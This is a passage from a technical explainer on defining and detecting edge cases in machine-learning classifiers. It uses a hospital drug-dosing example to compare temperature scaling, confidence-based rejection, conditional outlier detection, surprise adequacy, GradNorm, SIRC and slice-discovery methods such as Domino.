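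To choose T, engineers collect labelled cases that they didn't use for training. For each case they take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, then pick the T with the lowest average. This penalizes confident errors heavily, because a correct label with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the total, while one with a probability of 0.40 adds only 0.9.

The method works well as long as new data resemble the cases used to choose T. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), the method reduced one network's calibration error on a standard set of small photographs from 0.042 to 0.011. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, report a drop from 0.094 to 0.016 for ConvNeXt, a newer image classifier, on the large photograph collection ImageNet.

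But T is fixed once engineers have chosen it. Suppose the dose-band classifier has a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80, and temperature scaling lowers the mean confidence to 0.80. Then the manufacturer changes the drug's strength, and accuracy drops to 0.40. The patients' weights haven't changed, so the logits and confidence haven't either. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy is now 0.40, and the hospital can't choose a better T until it has new labels.

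Lehmann and colleagues tested this on satellite images. They took 16 image networks, trained a classification layer on top of each, and chose T using 400 clean images from each of four datasets. Then they added artificial clouds in five steps, up to full cover. Mean accuracy fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 at the third step and 0.15 at the fifth, and almost every model became overconfident. At the third step, temperature scaling raised the calibration error from 0.400 to 0.403 for the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for most of the others, which had learned from everyday photographs. The clouds were synthetic and the underlying networks stayed fixed, so real weather or further training might give different figures.

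Temperature scaling sometimes makes calibration worse. Hekler and colleagues tested six image classifiers on ImageNet and 97 altered or harder versions of it. Temperature scaling still helped the newer models on mild corruptions, but at the two most severe levels it raised the calibration error of one of them, EVA, by 0.018 and 0.034. This is probably because the newer models were underconfident on familiar photographs. Corrupting the images makes models more confident relative to their accuracy, which at first cancels out the underconfidence. If temperature scaling has already removed the underconfidence, the same corruption makes the model overconfident.

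Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real changes in the data, such as a new scanner for mammograms. They found that adding a few unrelated pictures of textures when choosing T improved calibration on the changed data, even for medical images. About one texture picture for every ten ordinary calibration images worked well. Adding the textures often made calibration worse on familiar data, and it didn't help ensembles, which average the outputs of several models. Ensembles were already better calibrated than single models, and classifiers built on large pretrained networks were also better calibrated.

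If only the mix of patients has changed, the hospital can also reweight its old labelled cases to match the new mix. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* gives two conditions for this. The relation between inputs and labels must stay the same, so reweighting isn't valid if the drug's strength has changed. The old data must also cover every kind of input in the new data, so reweighting isn't valid for the 250 kg patient either.

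### Rejecting outputs below a threshold

A hospital applies this view by setting a confidence threshold and having staff handle the outputs that fall below it. With 0-1 loss, the weighted-loss definition is this rule with a separate threshold for each level of importance, such as 0.92 in intensive care and 0.60 elsewhere.

Calibration has limited value for choosing which cases staff review. If they have time for 10% of cases, the system sends them the 10% with the lowest confidence, so only the order of the scores matters. A correction that lowers every score but keeps their order sends staff the same cases. Temperature scaling can change the order slightly when there are three or more classes. For example, an output with logits of 2, 1 and −10 has a top probability of 0.731, and one with logits of 2, 0.3 and 0.3 has 0.732. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.62 and 0.54, so the second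 output drops below the first because its two rival classes both gain probability. Rabanser and Papernot tested three networks on photographs in 100 classes and found that temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left the quality of the ranking almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the ranking the most.

When a hospital compares patients of different importance, the weighted definition depends on calibration more than plain rejection does, because multiplying a probability by a weight makes sense only if the probability is accurate. Suppose a classifier with only two dose bands gives 0.55 to a patient of weight 1 and 0.95 to a patient of weight 5. Their weighted losses are 0.45 and 0.25, so staff would see the less important patient first. With T = 2, the probabilities become 0.53 and 0.81, the losses become 0.47 and 0.93, and staff would see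 the more important patient first.

Changed data also damage the ranking. Lehmann and colleagues found that rejecting the least confident 10% of outputs on clean satellite images made the rest more accurate, but that this gain shrank to nothing as the artificial clouds thickened. Under heavy cloud, having staff review the rejected outputs would have left the error rate among the rest about the same. Rabanser and Papernot found that the ranking moved further from the ideal as they corrupted photographs more heavily, and that it also fell short of the ideal on tissue images from a different hospital. Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing rejection on the network's features instead of its confidence, for instance on the distance to the nearest training examples.

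### Edge cases that come and go with the model

If an edge case is an input that a particular model handles badly, then whether an input is an edge case depends on the version of the model. Once engineers retrain the model and it handles the input correctly, the input is no longer an edge case, even though the input itself has not changed.

Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, measured how much the set of errors can change in one update. They trained a network on half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, replaced it with a larger network trained on all of them, and compared the two on photographs from the original classes. The error rate fell from 25.55% to 22.32%. Yet 6.14% of the photographs went from right to wrong, a change that researchers call a negative flip. Per 10,000 photographs, these rates imply the following counts:

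| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 6,831 | 614 |
| **Old model wrong** | 937 | 1,618 |

The update removed 937 errors and introduced 614, so more than a quarter of the new model's 2,232 errors were new. Smaller updates probably change less. Ricci and colleagues trained every model in this comparison from scratch, which produces the most negative flips. Doubling the number of classes also makes negative flips more likely. The team's own training method, designed to preserve what the old model got right, reduced the share of negative flips to between 3.5% and 3.8%. Researchers apply the same measure to new versions of language models, according to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026).

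A team that reran only the old model's 2,555 errors would see the 937 improvements but none of the 614 new errors. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong, so the team also has to rerun cases that were not edge cases before.

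## The view that an edge case is an outlier in inputs and outputs together

The hospital can count negative flips only among patients whose right dose it knows. For a new patient, it has just a weight and a recommended dose, but it can check whether that pair is unusual among past prescriptions. A recommendation of 700 mg for a 70 kg patient stands out before anyone has worked out the right dose, however confident the model was.

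A third definition builds on this check and counts an input as an edge case if the input and the model's output together are an outlier among known pairs. Schmidt and colleagues' formula, P(x, y) ≈ 0, has the same form, but their y is the correct label, which often arrives late or never. In the joint definition, y is the model's output, which the hospital has as soon as the model runs.

### Three readings of "together"

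The definition has at least three readings. In the first, the input x and the output y are each unusual on their own, so p(x) and p(y) are both small. In the second, the pair is a joint outlier, so p(x, y), the probability of x and y occurring together, is small. In the third, the output is a conditional outlier, so p(y | x), the probability of y given x, is small, even if x and y are each common.

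Suppose the hospital groups its past prescriptions by weight and dose. One patient in ten is in the 70 kg group, and one in a thousand is in the 140 kg group. In each group, 90% of patients received the dose that fits their weight, and 0.9% received the dose that fits the other group. Nobody outside these two groups received 700 mg, the dose that fits the 140 kg group, so its overall probability is about 0.002. The hospital flags any probability below 0.01.

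| Case | p(x) | p(y given x) | p(x, y) | Each unusual? | Joint outlier? | Conditional outlier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 kg, 350 mg | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | No | No | No |
| 140 kg, 700 mg | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 70 kg, 700 mg | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.0009 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 140 kg, 350 mg | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.000009 | No | Yes | Yes |

The 140 kg patient's 700 mg dose is correct, but the doses in the last two rows are errors. A search for values that are each unusual flags that correct dose because both numbers are rare, and misses both errors because one number in each pair is common. A search for joint outliers finds both errors but also flags the correct dose. Only the search for conditional outliers flags both errors and none of the correct doses.

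The joint probability can't do this because it adds up two different kinds of oddness:

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x)

The base-10 logarithm of the joint probability is −3 − 0.05 = −3.05 for the 140 kg patient on 700 mg and −1 − 2.05 = −3.05 for the 70 kg patient on 700 mg. Both pairs therefore have a joint probability of about 0.0009, even though the first is a rare patient treated normally and the second is an ordinary patient treated oddly. No threshold on p(x, y) could flag one group without the other, and the hospital would expect about 90 of each among 100,000 patients.

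The joint probability p(x, y) cannot exceed p(x), because p(y | x) is at most 1. Any input rarer than the threshold is therefore a joint outlier whatever the model returns, so defining edge cases as joint outliers produces all the false alarms that defining them as rare inputs does.

A joint detector can also miss errors. Hong and Hauskrecht (2016), in *Detecting Unusual Input-Output Associations in Multivariate Conditional Data*, give the example of photographs that people have tagged with keywords. A detector run on images and tags together may flag a correctly tagged photograph of a rare subject and miss a wrong tag on a photograph of a common subject.

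Hong, Liu and Hauskrecht (2017), in *Detection of Abnormal Input-Output Associations*, add that wrong tags are especially easy to miss when image features far outnumber tags. One of their collections has 294 image features and 6 tags per photograph. If the features were independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, two photographs with the same tags would typically be about 24.25 apart. Changing one tag from 0 to 1 on one of them would increase that distance to only 24.27.

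To compare the approaches, they switched one tag on 1% of the photographs in two collections, one of 2,407 and one of 2,000. They then ran two standard outlier detectors on the images and tags together, on the tags alone, and on the tags' conditional probabilities. Both detectors were best at finding the photographs with switched tags when they used the conditional probabilities. The test suits the conditional reading because switching a tag leaves the photograph unchanged, so the planted errors were no more likely to fall on unusual inputs than on ordinary ones.

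### Alerts about unusual treatment decisions

Milos Hauskrecht and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh have worked on conditional outliers since 2007, mainly to catch medical errors. Several of their early papers were posted to a preprint server only in 2026, so the method looks newer than it is. *Evidence-based anomaly detection in clinical domains* (2007) proposed comparing each decision about a patient with decisions about similar past patients. *Adaptive Graph-Based Algorithms for Conditional Anomaly Detection and Semi-Supervised Learning* (Valko, 2011) illustrates the idea with a drug whose dose rises with age. The conditional outlier is a young patient who receives a dose that is common among older patients but not among patients of that age. An ordinary outlier detector would instead flag patients with rare diseases or unusual combinations of symptoms.

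The group's alert system works in five steps:

1. Divide each patient's record at 8 a.m. every day. Everything recorded up to that time describes the patient's state, x. Each test or drug that staff did or did not order over the next 24 hours is an action, y.
2. Turn the state into numbers, such as the latest result of a blood test and its change since the previous one. The system had 9,282 such features.
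3. For each action, train a classifier on past patients to estimate p(y | x).
4. Compute the anomaly score, Anom(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x).
5. Score the same action against the patient's state the next morning, and use the smaller of the two scores as the alert score.

The last step prevents alerts about decisions that have since become reasonable. Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues (2010), in *Conditional Outlier Detection for Clinical Alerting*, describe a heart surgery patient who has taken the blood thinner heparin for six days and whose platelet count is falling. Heparin can cause a life-threatening reaction, and doctors would typically order an HPF4 test to confirm it. Suppose 95% of similar past patients had the test, but this patient's doctors don't order it. The missing order has a probability of 0.05 and an anomaly score of 0.95. If the platelets recover overnight and only 40% of past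 patients in the new state had the test, the second score and the alert score are both 0.40. If the platelets keep falling and 90% of past patients in that state had the test, the alert score is 0.90.

In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2013) evaluated the system on the records of 4,486 heart surgery patients. They trained it on 2,878 patients from 2002 to 2004 and applied it to 1,608 from 2005 and 2006. They discarded 443 of the 1,149 classifiers for predicting the staff's actions too poorly. Fifteen physicians then reviewed 222 alerts, with three reviewing each alert. An alert counted as useful if at least two of the three found it useful.

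| Subject of the alert | Useful, all alerts | Useful, alert score of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Missing laboratory test | 67 of 101 (66%) | 51 of 70 (73%) |
| Drug continued unexpectedly | 32 of 66 (48%) | 10 of 19 (53%) |
| Missing drug | 22 of 55 (40%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| All | 121 of 222 (55%) | 66 of 99 (67%) |

The share of useful alerts rose from 25% at the lowest scores to about two thirds at the highest, but the score was only a moderate guide to which alerts were useful (AUROC 0.64). The 2010 report on the same study gave a wider range, from 19% to 72%. Both reports counted 121 useful alerts out of 222, but they used different methods to convert the classifiers' raw scores into probabilities, which probably explains the difference. The physicians often disagreed with each other. Chance-corrected agreement between pairs of reviewers ranged from 0.18 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect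 agreement.

One useful alert concerned a patient who took the thyroid drug levothyroxine before surgery. The hospital ordered a week's supply, but nobody renewed the order when the patient stayed longer than planned. In one false alarm, the system recommended continuing heparin two days after an operation. That patient had gone back to the operating room because of bleeding, which makes a blood thinner dangerous, but only the written notes recorded this, and the system did not use them. Like the reduced dose for a patient with kidney disease, the decision to withhold heparin was sensible but looked unusual without the full record.

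Hauskrecht and colleagues compare their results with those of drug safety systems whose users dismiss 49% to 96% of alerts. The comparison favours their system because they chose the 222 alerts from 4,870 candidates, giving preference to high scores and patients with several alerts, and because the reviewing physicians did not have to deal with alerts during a working day. The physicians also reviewed only decisions that the system had flagged, so the study can't show how many errors the system missed.

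An earlier experiment illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases. In *Conditional anomaly detection methods for patient-management alert systems* (2008), Valko, Cooper and colleagues looked for artificially reversed decisions about the HPF4 test in 34,589 patient states. The hospital's existing rule raised 1,888 alarms, of which 136 (7.2%) were correct. At the reported threshold, the conditional detector raised 537 alarms, of which 84 (15.6%) were correct. Its alarms were about twice as likely to be correct, but it caught 52 fewer reversed decisions.

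### Cases with few or no neighbours

A conditional probability is hard to estimate without similar cases. It equals p(x, y) / p(x), so for a 250 kg patient, whose weight never occurs in the records, the hospital would have to divide zero by zero. A few similar patients may not be enough either. Suppose one in ten 140 kg patients rightly gets a reduced dose, and the records contain five patients of that weight. The chance that none of the five got the reduced dose is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The hospital would then estimate the probability of a reduced dose as zero, even when the next one was correct.

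In *Conditional Anomaly Detection with Soft Harmonic Functions*, Valko, Kveton and colleagues (2011) call cases far from the past data isolated points. Such a case may still be much closer to cases with one label than to cases with another, so a method that relies on relative distances can be very confident about a patient's label even when the patient resembles nobody in the records.

Fringe points, which lie at the edge of the region occupied by cases with the same label, pose a similar problem. For example, the heaviest patient correctly assigned to the medium dose band may look anomalous because few patients in that band weigh that much.

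Their method connects similar cases in a network and lets labels spread along the links. Each case has a label y of +1 or −1, such as "test ordered" or "test not ordered", and the links weaken quickly with distance. The method computes a soft label ℓ between −1 and +1 for each case, which reflects the labels around it, and scores the case by the difference:

anomaly score = |ℓ − y|

To keep isolated and fringe points from getting high scores, they link every case to one extra node with a label of 0. All these extra links have the same small weight, γ. A simplified version that uses only a case's direct neighbours shows the effect:

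ℓ = sum of (link weight × neighbour's label) / (sum of link weights + γ)

Suppose γ is 0.1 and a patient has the label −1 while all the neighbours have +1. If the patient's links have a total weight of 5, ℓ is 5/5.1 = 0.98 and the anomaly score is 1.98, close to the maximum of 2. For an isolated patient whose links have a total weight of 0.001, ℓ is 0.001/0.101 = 0.01 and the score is 1.01. Without the extra node, both patients would score 2.

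This reduces false alarms, but it also lowers the score of the 250 kg patient for whom the model recommends 10 mg, the worst error in the dosing example. An engineer who looks for conditional outliers therefore needs a separate check for unusual inputs, such as measuring the distance to the nearest training examples.

### Where the conditional probability comes from

In the Pittsburgh studies, clinicians made the decisions, and the probabilities came from classifiers trained on other patients' records. A hospital that wants to check a model this way must also get p(y | x) from a source other than that model.

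If the anomaly score used the dose-band classifier's own probabilities, it would equal 1 minus the confidence score, and the hospital would be ranking outputs by confidence again. With three bands, the highest probability is at least one third, so the anomaly score could not exceed two thirds. The original dosing model would be even less useful for checking itself, because it returns one fixed dose for each weight, so its own output always has a probability of 1.

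A log of the model's past outputs has a similar weakness. If a faulty update doubles the dose for every patient around 70 kg, 700 mg will soon be the usual dose for that weight in the log, and a correct 350 mg will be the outlier. Valko and colleagues point out that nearest-neighbour methods miss clusters of anomalies, because each anomaly has others like it nearby.

The hospital could check the model's doses against doctors' past prescriptions, labelled cases or a second model, but each has errors of its own. If doctors have routinely underdosed heavy patients, a correct dose for such a patient will look unusual. If the manufacturer changes the drug's strength, the old prescriptions will be wrong in the same way as the model's recommendations, so the check will miss the errors. A second model trained on the same records may repeat the first one's mistakes. If the first model makes ten errors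 and the second returns the same wrong dose band in six of those cases, comparing their outputs can reveal at most four of the errors.

Some reference models also estimate probabilities better than others. Hong and Hauskrecht allow for this when a case has several outputs, such as the tags on a photograph. They train a separate model for each tag, which estimates the probability of the tag's actual value given the image and the other tags. They then combine the results:

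outlier score = −sum over all tags of [wᵢ × log ρᵢ]

Here ρᵢ is the estimated probability for tag i, and wᵢ is a weight that reflects the reliability of that tag's model. Suppose a beach photograph has six tags. Five have a probability of 0.9, and the sixth, "urban", has a probability of 0.02. With all weights at 1 and natural logarithms, the score is 4.44, compared with 0.63 if all six tags had a probability of 0.9. If the "urban" model is unreliable and has a weight of 0.2, the score drops to 1.31. The lower weight prevents some false alarms, but it would also hide a tag that is wrong.

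### Surprise adequacy

Engineers who test a neural network can also compare a new case with the features that the network computed for its training data. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, do this separately for each output class. They reason that an input can be surprising as an example of the class the network chose, even if it is unsurprising compared with the training data as a whole. Their distance-based score is a ratio:

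DSA(x) = distance a / distance b

Distance a runs from the new input to the nearest training case that the network puts in the same class. Distance b runs from that training case to the nearest one that the network puts in a different class. A high ratio of a to b means that the new input is far from training cases with the same output, compared with the gap between classes.

Suppose the dose-band classifier has one feature, with low-band training cases at 1, 2 and 3 and medium-band cases at 9, 10 and 11.

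| New patient's feature | Output | Distance a | Distance b | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Low | 4 to 3 = 1 | 3 to 9 = 6 | 0.17 |
| 4 | Medium | 4 to 9 = 5 | 9 to 3 = 6 | 0.83 |
| 30 | Medium | 30 to 11 = 19 | 11 to 3 = 8 | 2.38 |

The first two patients have the same input, but the score is five times as high for the one whose output doesn't fit. The third patient's score is even higher because the input is far from everything, although medium is the closer band. The score therefore combines how unusual the input is with how unusual the output is for that input, as the joint probability does.

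Kim and colleagues also propose a density-based version, which takes the negative logarithm of the density of the new input's features among training cases with the same output class. It measures how improbable the input is given the output, while conditional outlier detection measures the reverse. A patient with rare features can therefore score high even when the dose is right.

Both versions depend on the network under test. The network's outputs also sort the training cases into classes, so any case it misclassifies is put in the wrong class. If the features come from the last layer before the output, they largely determine the output, so the network will rarely return "medium" for a patient whose features are close to those of low-band cases. The distance-based score also needs classes, so it isn't suitable for a model that returns a number, such as the original dosing model or one that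 sets a steering angle.

Kim and colleagues designed the scores mainly for choosing test cases. They divide the range of scores up to a chosen limit into equal intervals and measure the share of intervals that contain at least one test case. With a limit of 2 and four intervals, the first two patients in the table would cover half the intervals, and the patient at 2.38 would be above the limit. Kim and colleagues set a limit because extremely surprising inputs, such as a traffic sign given to a classifier of animal photographs, may be irrelevant.

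In *Corner Case Data Description and Detection* (2021), Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues use the ratio to look for misclassified inputs and inputs that a small change would push into the wrong class. They found that a single odd training case can hide a similar new one. Suppose the training data also include a medium-band case at 30, and a new patient at 30.1 gets the output "medium". Distance a is 0.1 and distance b is 27, so the score is only 0.004. One of their remedies replaces the nearest case in each class with the average of a small group of cases around it, and measures both distances from the new input. With groups of three, the averages are 17 for the medium band and 2 for the low band, and the score rises to 13.1/28.1 = 0.47.

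### GradNorm

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, propose a score that doesn't require stored training cases. They call it GradNorm. It starts from the difference between the classifier's probabilities and a uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. They compute how fast this difference would change with each weight in the network's last layer, and add up the absolute values. With C classes and no temperature scaling, the sum reduces to a product:

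GradNorm = U × V / C

U = sum of |xᵢ| over all features

V = sum of |1 − C × pⱼ| over all classes

U measures the size of the features, and V measures how far the output is from uniform. Familiar inputs tend to have larger features and more concentrated probabilities, so a low GradNorm score suggests an unfamiliar input.

Suppose a patient's features are 2, 1 and 3, so U is 6. With the dose-band classifier's earlier probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, V is 1.53 + 0.66 + 0.87 = 3.06, and the score is 6.13. If each of the three bands had a probability of one third, V and the score would both be 0.

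Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm with a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They measured how well GradNorm separated ImageNet photographs from four collections of images from other classes, which showed plants and animals, scenes, places and textures. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar images that GradNorm accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

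| Score | Average AUROC | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Features only (U) | 74.65% | 71.00% |
| Output only (V) | 81.66% | 73.18% |
| Both (U × V) | 86.31% | 54.70% |

The combination beat both of its parts on all four collections, which supports using features and outputs together to recognize unfamiliar inputs. This result does not show whether such scores also find wrong outputs. Network size also mattered, since tripling the width within one family of networks lowered the average AUROC from 84.63% to 78.89%.

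GradNorm doesn't measure whether the output fits the input, although Huang and colleagues say it captures joint information from features and output. V is the same regardless of which class gets which probability. If the classifier gave 0.844 to the medium band instead of the low one, with the same features, the score would still be 6.13. The 70 kg patient with a dose for someone twice as heavy could therefore look normal.

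You also can't tell from the product which part was unusual. Suppose one patient has ordinary features, with a U of 6, but an uncertain output, with a top probability of two thirds that makes V equal to 2. Another has weak features, with a U of only 3, but a top probability close to 1, so V is close to 4 and a confidence threshold would accept the output. Both patients have a GradNorm score of about 4.

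### Adjusting confidence with SIRC

A hospital that sends a model's doubtful cases to staff wants to catch unfamiliar inputs as well as the model's errors on familiar ones. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) points out that these aims can conflict. A detector can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs more clearly by giving all familiar inputs high scores, but this can make it worse at finding errors, because the familiar inputs that the model gets wrong also score high.

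Their method, SIRC, keeps the ranking by confidence almost unchanged for ordinary inputs and lowers the score of a case whose features look unfamiliar:

SIRC = −(1 − confidence) × (1 + exp(−b × (S − a)))

S is a feature score that tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs, such as the total size of the features. Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the average of S on familiar data, and b to 1 divided by the standard deviation. If S has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, then a is 7 and b is 1.

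| Confidence | Feature score S | SIRC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | −0.05 |
| 0.60 | 10 | −0.42 |
| 0.95 | 5 | −0.42 |
| 0.999 | 5 | −0.01 |

Scores closer to zero are better. At the average feature score, SIRC barely changes the ranking by confidence. When S drops to 5, an output with a confidence of 0.95 gets the same SIRC score as an ordinary output with a confidence of 0.60.

Adding the two scores would change the ranking of ordinary cases. If the hospital added one tenth of S to the confidence, an output with a confidence of 0.90 and an S of 11 would score 2.00 and rank above one with 0.95 and 9, which would score 1.85. SIRC ranks the more confident output higher, at −0.06 against −0.10. If the hospital multiplied confidence by S instead, adding a constant to every S could change the ranking. The output with 0.95 and 5 would rank below the one with 0.60 and 10, but above it if every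 S were 100 points higher.

The last row of the SIRC table shows a weakness of the formula. The feature score multiplies the gap between the confidence and 1, so it has little effect when that gap is tiny. An output with a confidence of 0.999 and unfamiliar features ranks above an ordinary one with 0.95. SIRC would rank it lower only if its features were much more unfamiliar. With an S of 0, for example, its SIRC score would be −1.10.

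Like GradNorm, SIRC doesn't check whether the chosen class fits the features when S is the total feature size. Shin and Kim's detector, CANARY, takes class into account. It removes the directions in which the training features vary most, then uses what remains to measure the distance from a new input to training cases class by class. It converts this distance into a percentile and combines it with the confidence score using a single weight. Shin and Kim remove those directions because they found that many feature-based detectors measure how well the classes are separated, which the confidence score already reflects.

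CANARY also combines both parts into one number, but staff may need to see them separately to decide what to do. In the SIRC example, two patients have a score of −0.42. One has a confidence of 0.60 and ordinary features, so a doctor has to choose between dose bands. The other has a confidence of 0.95 and unfamiliar features, so someone should first check whether the recorded weight is correct and whether the training data cover such patients.

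## The view that failures should be sought in groups of inputs

If staff check either of those patients and find a wrong dose, they still won't know whether the model has a fault, because even a model that is right for 90% of patients gets one in ten wrong. Suppose instead that they check 40 patients with kidney disease and find 12 wrong doses. If the model's error rate for these patients were also 10%, only about one in 2,600 samples of 40 would contain 12 or more errors. The hospital now has good evidence of a fault, and knows which patients to protect and which cases to add to the training data.

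Engineers who take this view look for failures in slices, which are groups of inputs with a shared trait. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) calls a failure systematic if the model consistently does worse on such a group. To test a trait, it takes cases with the same label and compares the error rates of those with and without the trait.

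A slice can reveal a fault even when none of its members is an outlier. The original dosing model receives only a weight, so it recommends 350 mg for a 70 kg patient with kidney disease, and both numbers are ordinary. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example. Models trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays have learned to look for chest drains, the tubes used to treat the condition. These models often make errors on patients without a drain, including those whose collapsed lung has not yet been treated. A high error rate among X-rays without drains would reveal the cause, which an investigator could not identify from one missed X-ray.

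The overall error rate can hide such a group. If a model's error rate is 40% for 2% of patients and 5% for the rest, its overall rate is 5.7%. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey of monitoring research, *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, that failures often occur in small subsets that overall measures don't reveal.

The calculation for the 40 kidney patients applies only if the hospital chose that group before looking at the errors. If it searched 2,600 groups of 40, it should expect about one to have 12 or more errors by chance. *CASPER* (2026), which uses slices to decide which tests to rerun first when a system built on a language model changes, notes that an exhaustive search through a dataset's recorded traits can generate many slices. The hospital therefore needs fresh cases to confirm any slice it finds by searching.

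### Finding slices with Domino

Hospital records may have a column for kidney disease, but an X-ray archive often has none for chest drains. Slice discovery methods look for groups whose shared trait nobody has recorded. Domino does this in three steps:

1. Compute features for each labelled test case with a separate network, such as CLIP, which learned from captioned images to give an image and a matching phrase similar features.
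2. Sort the cases into clusters by their features, their labels and the tested model's outputs.
3. Compare each cluster's average features with those of thousands of phrases, and return the closest phrase as a description.

The second step uses a mixture model. For each case, it gives cluster j the weight

P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

P(j) is cluster j's share of all cases, z is the case's features, y is its label and ŷ is the model's output. Dividing cluster j's weight by the sum of the weights over all clusters gives the probability that the case belongs to cluster j. The algorithm alternates between computing these probabilities and re-estimating the clusters until the fit stops improving.

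The exponent γ sets how much the labels and outputs count compared with the features. Suppose the dose-band classifier's test cases form two clusters of equal size, one healthy and one faulty. In both clusters, 90% of patients get the output "medium". In the healthy cluster, 90% of patients have the label "medium" and 10% have the label "low", while in the faulty cluster 90% have the label "low". A new patient has the label "low", the output "medium", and features that are 20 times as probable in the healthy cluster as in the faulty one.

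| γ | Probability that the patient belongs to the faulty cluster |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 80% |

At γ = 0, Domino would group similar patients and ignore errors. At a high γ, it would group patients with the same kind of error even if they had little else in common, which would leave engineers with nothing to describe or fix. Like the joint definition of an edge case, the mixture model uses inputs and outputs together, but it finds dense groups instead of isolated points, and it also needs labels.

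Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a model and at least one slice on which the model was known to do badly. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some slices were rare in the training data, some had many wrong labels, and some lacked a feature that usually appeared with the right answer, such as the chest drains seen in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Some models were real and others were simulated, with errors planted in the slice.

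Eyuboglu and colleagues report that Domino identified only 36% of the known slices in a test where every setting contained one, though this was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On the slices that lacked a usual accompanying feature, a simple baseline that sorted cases by label and output did better than Domino's mixture model. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give engineers a false sense of security.

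For photographs and real models, features from separate networks scored nearly 15 percentage points higher than features from the model under test. If a model hasn't learned to distinguish a group of inputs, its own features may not separate that group from the rest.

### What newer methods add

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) retests Domino on four datasets with known failing groups. It also presents a method of the same name for concept bottleneck models, which first predict traits that people can name, such as "dark skin", and then predict the class from those traits alone. The method finds the traits that most affect the output on misclassified cases, clusters those cases by the model's scores for these traits, and names the traits that best explain each cluster.

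The table compares the two methods on the same concept bottleneck models. "Top ten" is the share of a cluster's ten most typical cases that belong to the known failing group, and "whole cluster" is the share of all its cases that belong to that group.

| Dataset | Example of a failing group | Domino, top ten | Domino, whole cluster | CB-SLICE, top ten | CB-SLICE, whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
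| Waterbirds | Land birds photographed over water | 62% | 24% | 83% | 76% |
| CelebA | Men with blond hair | 64% | 53% | 84% | 66% |
| MetaShift | Cats outdoors | 86% | 40% | 91% | 86% |
| MNIST-Sum | A pair of ones without the usual red colour | 41% | 2% | 100% | 95% |

The most typical images in a Domino cluster often belonged to the failing group even when most of the cluster did not, so an engineer who looked at only ten of them would overestimate how well the cluster matched the fault. CB-SLICE did better on every measure, but it had an advantage in the comparison because it clusters only misclassified cases, among which failing groups are more common. It also needs a list of traits for the data, so it could name kidney disease as the cause of the wrong doses only if kidney disease was on the list.

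Descriptions can also mislead. Domino described one group of misclassified women in CelebA as "man", and another method described the group as "native". On Waterbirds, the background does not fully explain the errors on land birds over water, since the model classified about 80% of those birds correctly. Konforti and colleagues also traced one group of errors to the bird's size. About 94% of the birds labelled medium-sized were water birds, so the model tended to misclassify land birds that it took for medium-sized. Zhang et al. (2025), in *GH-ESD*, criticize Domino more generally because its slices are regions of a feature space, which may not match any concept that people understand. Their method instead tests stated hypotheses about where a model fails.

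### Whether people can use the slices

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether slices help people find real faults in a model that detects objects. The researchers gave 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. For each group, the students described where they thought the model did badly, such as on broccoli on pizza. The researchers then looked for other photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object.

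| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that matched more of the photographs were no more likely to be correct. For Domino and PlaneSpot, 60% of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups from these two methods.

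Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods mislead people because they select for errors. Suppose a model misses 20 of 200 stop signs in snow, the same 10% it misses in other weather. A method that puts those 20 together would show a coherent group of snowy errors, even though the model does no worse in snow. An engineer can discover this by measuring the error rate on other snowy photographs, including those the model got right.

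Later work hasn't always made this check. In the *HiBug2* (2025) user study, four practitioners compared the method with its predecessor. All four preferred HiBug2 on every criterion, but none of the criteria measured whether the faults the methods described were real.

### Drift alarms and false alarms

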